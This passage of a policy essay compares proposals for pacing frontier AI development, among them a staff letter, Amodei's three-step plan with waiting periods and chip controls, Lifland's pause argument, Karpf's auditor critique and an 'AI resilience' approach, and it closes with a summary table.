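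The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want one, but wanted the option to slow down later with a third party's support.

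The letter treats verification more honestly than most of the 2023 proposals did, because the signatories present it as work that engineers and governments still have to do. Its vague request also made it easier for rivals to sign together. But a slowdown would need a limit, a body to apply it and an event to trigger it, and the letter specifies none of these.

It may also take more time than its signatories have. Altman and Pachocki expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. By Ansari's estimates, chip meters could not be in wide use until years after that. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented when he signed that companies should begin designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

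### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed a sequence in September 2026:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

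The steps need not happen strictly in order. A company can take the first by itself and democracies can take the second together, so the plan can start before Beijing agrees to take part and relies on its buy-in only later. The embedded evaluators would also cover models that never reach a release check.

The size of the American lead over China limits what this sequence can achieve. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the lead is only about seven months, so a year's slowdown would probably use it up unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei considers it unacceptable for authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

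Amodei would protect the lead by withholding chips. In the September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The second step therefore relies on the chip premise. The controls also make the third step harder, as Beijing's hostile response shows, although they did not prevent the September deal on an incident channel.

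In November Amodei proposed laws to support the plan, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the idea but estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The estimate is very uncertain and rests on the generous assumption that the rule would cover every small improvement. A two-month delay would fit within the American lead but is far shorter than a year or two.

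Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is one of the deals Lifland has in mind. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei's sequence might nearly suffice if that takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, almost all of the benefit has to come from its third step, which is the least developed.

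Others object to the people in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which could abandon any part that got in its way. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent without a government behind them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf predicts that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron.

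This objection has a partial answer. Amodei's November proposals would legally require access for evaluators, and a waiting period would restrict the leading developer at least as much as its rivals. But Congress has not yet passed a law requiring evaluators, and such a law would not remove the difference in pay.

The Toda Peace Institute made a different criticism of an earlier plan by Amodei for a coalition of democracies. It argues that if the risks are global, a body with legitimacy beyond one coalition should have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to help set testing standards. This would give those states a say in risks that other countries create. It would also bring in many governments with no frontier developers, but the United States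 and China could still refuse to take part.

### Building defences instead

Someone who thinks the premises have already failed could stop trying to control who has advanced AI and prepare for everyone to have it. Altman and Pachocki use the term "AI resilience" for the organisations and systems that help society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They compare it to the seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that made cars safe enough for wide use. Under this approach, international institutions would help countries build defences and warn one another of new dangers, without inspecting data centres or limiting training.

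The best argument for resilience is that a good defence works whichever model the attacker uses. Lehane endorsed a Californian bill that would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or make the machines that produce it to follow federal screening standards. Someone planning to make a virus might get excellent advice from an AI but would still need the physical material. Screening could stop that person whether the advice came from a stolen model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Screening also doesn't depend on where the model's developer is based or how much compute the training took.

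Defences also require less from governments. A country that repairs its hospital computers is safer even if no other country does the same, so the work need not wait for a treaty. A warning service needs only minimal cooperation, and it could copy ICAO's practice of telling every member about an immediate danger. The defences would still help if a stronger agency existed but missed something.

But defenders need time, and Lehane cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the leading models can help strengthen important systems before attackers have similar models. Suppose a hospital group starts replacing its vulnerable equipment when a model with a dangerous capability is released, and needs 12 months to finish. If the capability becomes available to anyone four months after the release, the hospitals are exposed for eight months. If the warning service could alert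 them two months before the release, they would be exposed for six. Resilience can therefore work even when capabilities spread quickly, but it works much better if someone has access to unreleased models and permission to share what they find. Sharing is also risky, because a leaked warning about an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, will be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers could do great damage first. Superintelligence might also create new kinds of weapons, and a single catastrophic weapon with no defence would defeat the strategy.

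The comparison with cars has the same weakness. Societies learned to make driving safer over decades of accidents, each of which harmed only a few people, whereas an engineered pandemic might leave no chance to correct mistakes. Cars are also regulated through licences and crash tests, which control who may drive and what manufacturers may sell. Such controls are closer to what an agency does than to pure defence, and nobody needs a licence to run a downloaded model.

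Resilience is not enough, as this objection shows, but prevention may no longer be possible. Once anyone can download a model that makes an unstoppable attack easy, a limit on future training comes too late. The objection is strongest for capabilities that no model has yet. Altman and Pachocki also want more than resilience against those, since the organisation they propose could slow development while defences catch up.

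The table compares what each proposal changed with what it still has to assume.

| Proposal | What it drops or repairs | What the repair costs | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in return for certified regulation (2024) | Gives states a reason to join | Works only while good chips are scarce | Control of chips, and compute as a measure of danger |
| Treaty against large training runs (2025) | Slows the efficiency gains that loosen compute limits | Governments must police research | American and Chinese consent, and control of nearly all chips |
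| US-led body that includes China (May 2026) | Relies on capability tests more than compute, and on existing institutes | Its judgements are only as good as the tests | American and Chinese consent, and a reward that outsiders can't soon download |
| Staff letter (July 2026) | Treats verification as something still to build | Sets no limit, trigger or deadline | Years of development time, and government support |
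| Three steps to pace AI (September 2026) | Starts without China, and looks inside companies | The slowdown can last only as long as the American lead, and export controls antagonise China | Control of chips, binding rules at home and, later, Chinese consent |
| Resilience | Does without control of chips, compute limits and slow diffusion | Leaves people exposed to attacks that outrun defence | Some warning time, and tests that can find danger |
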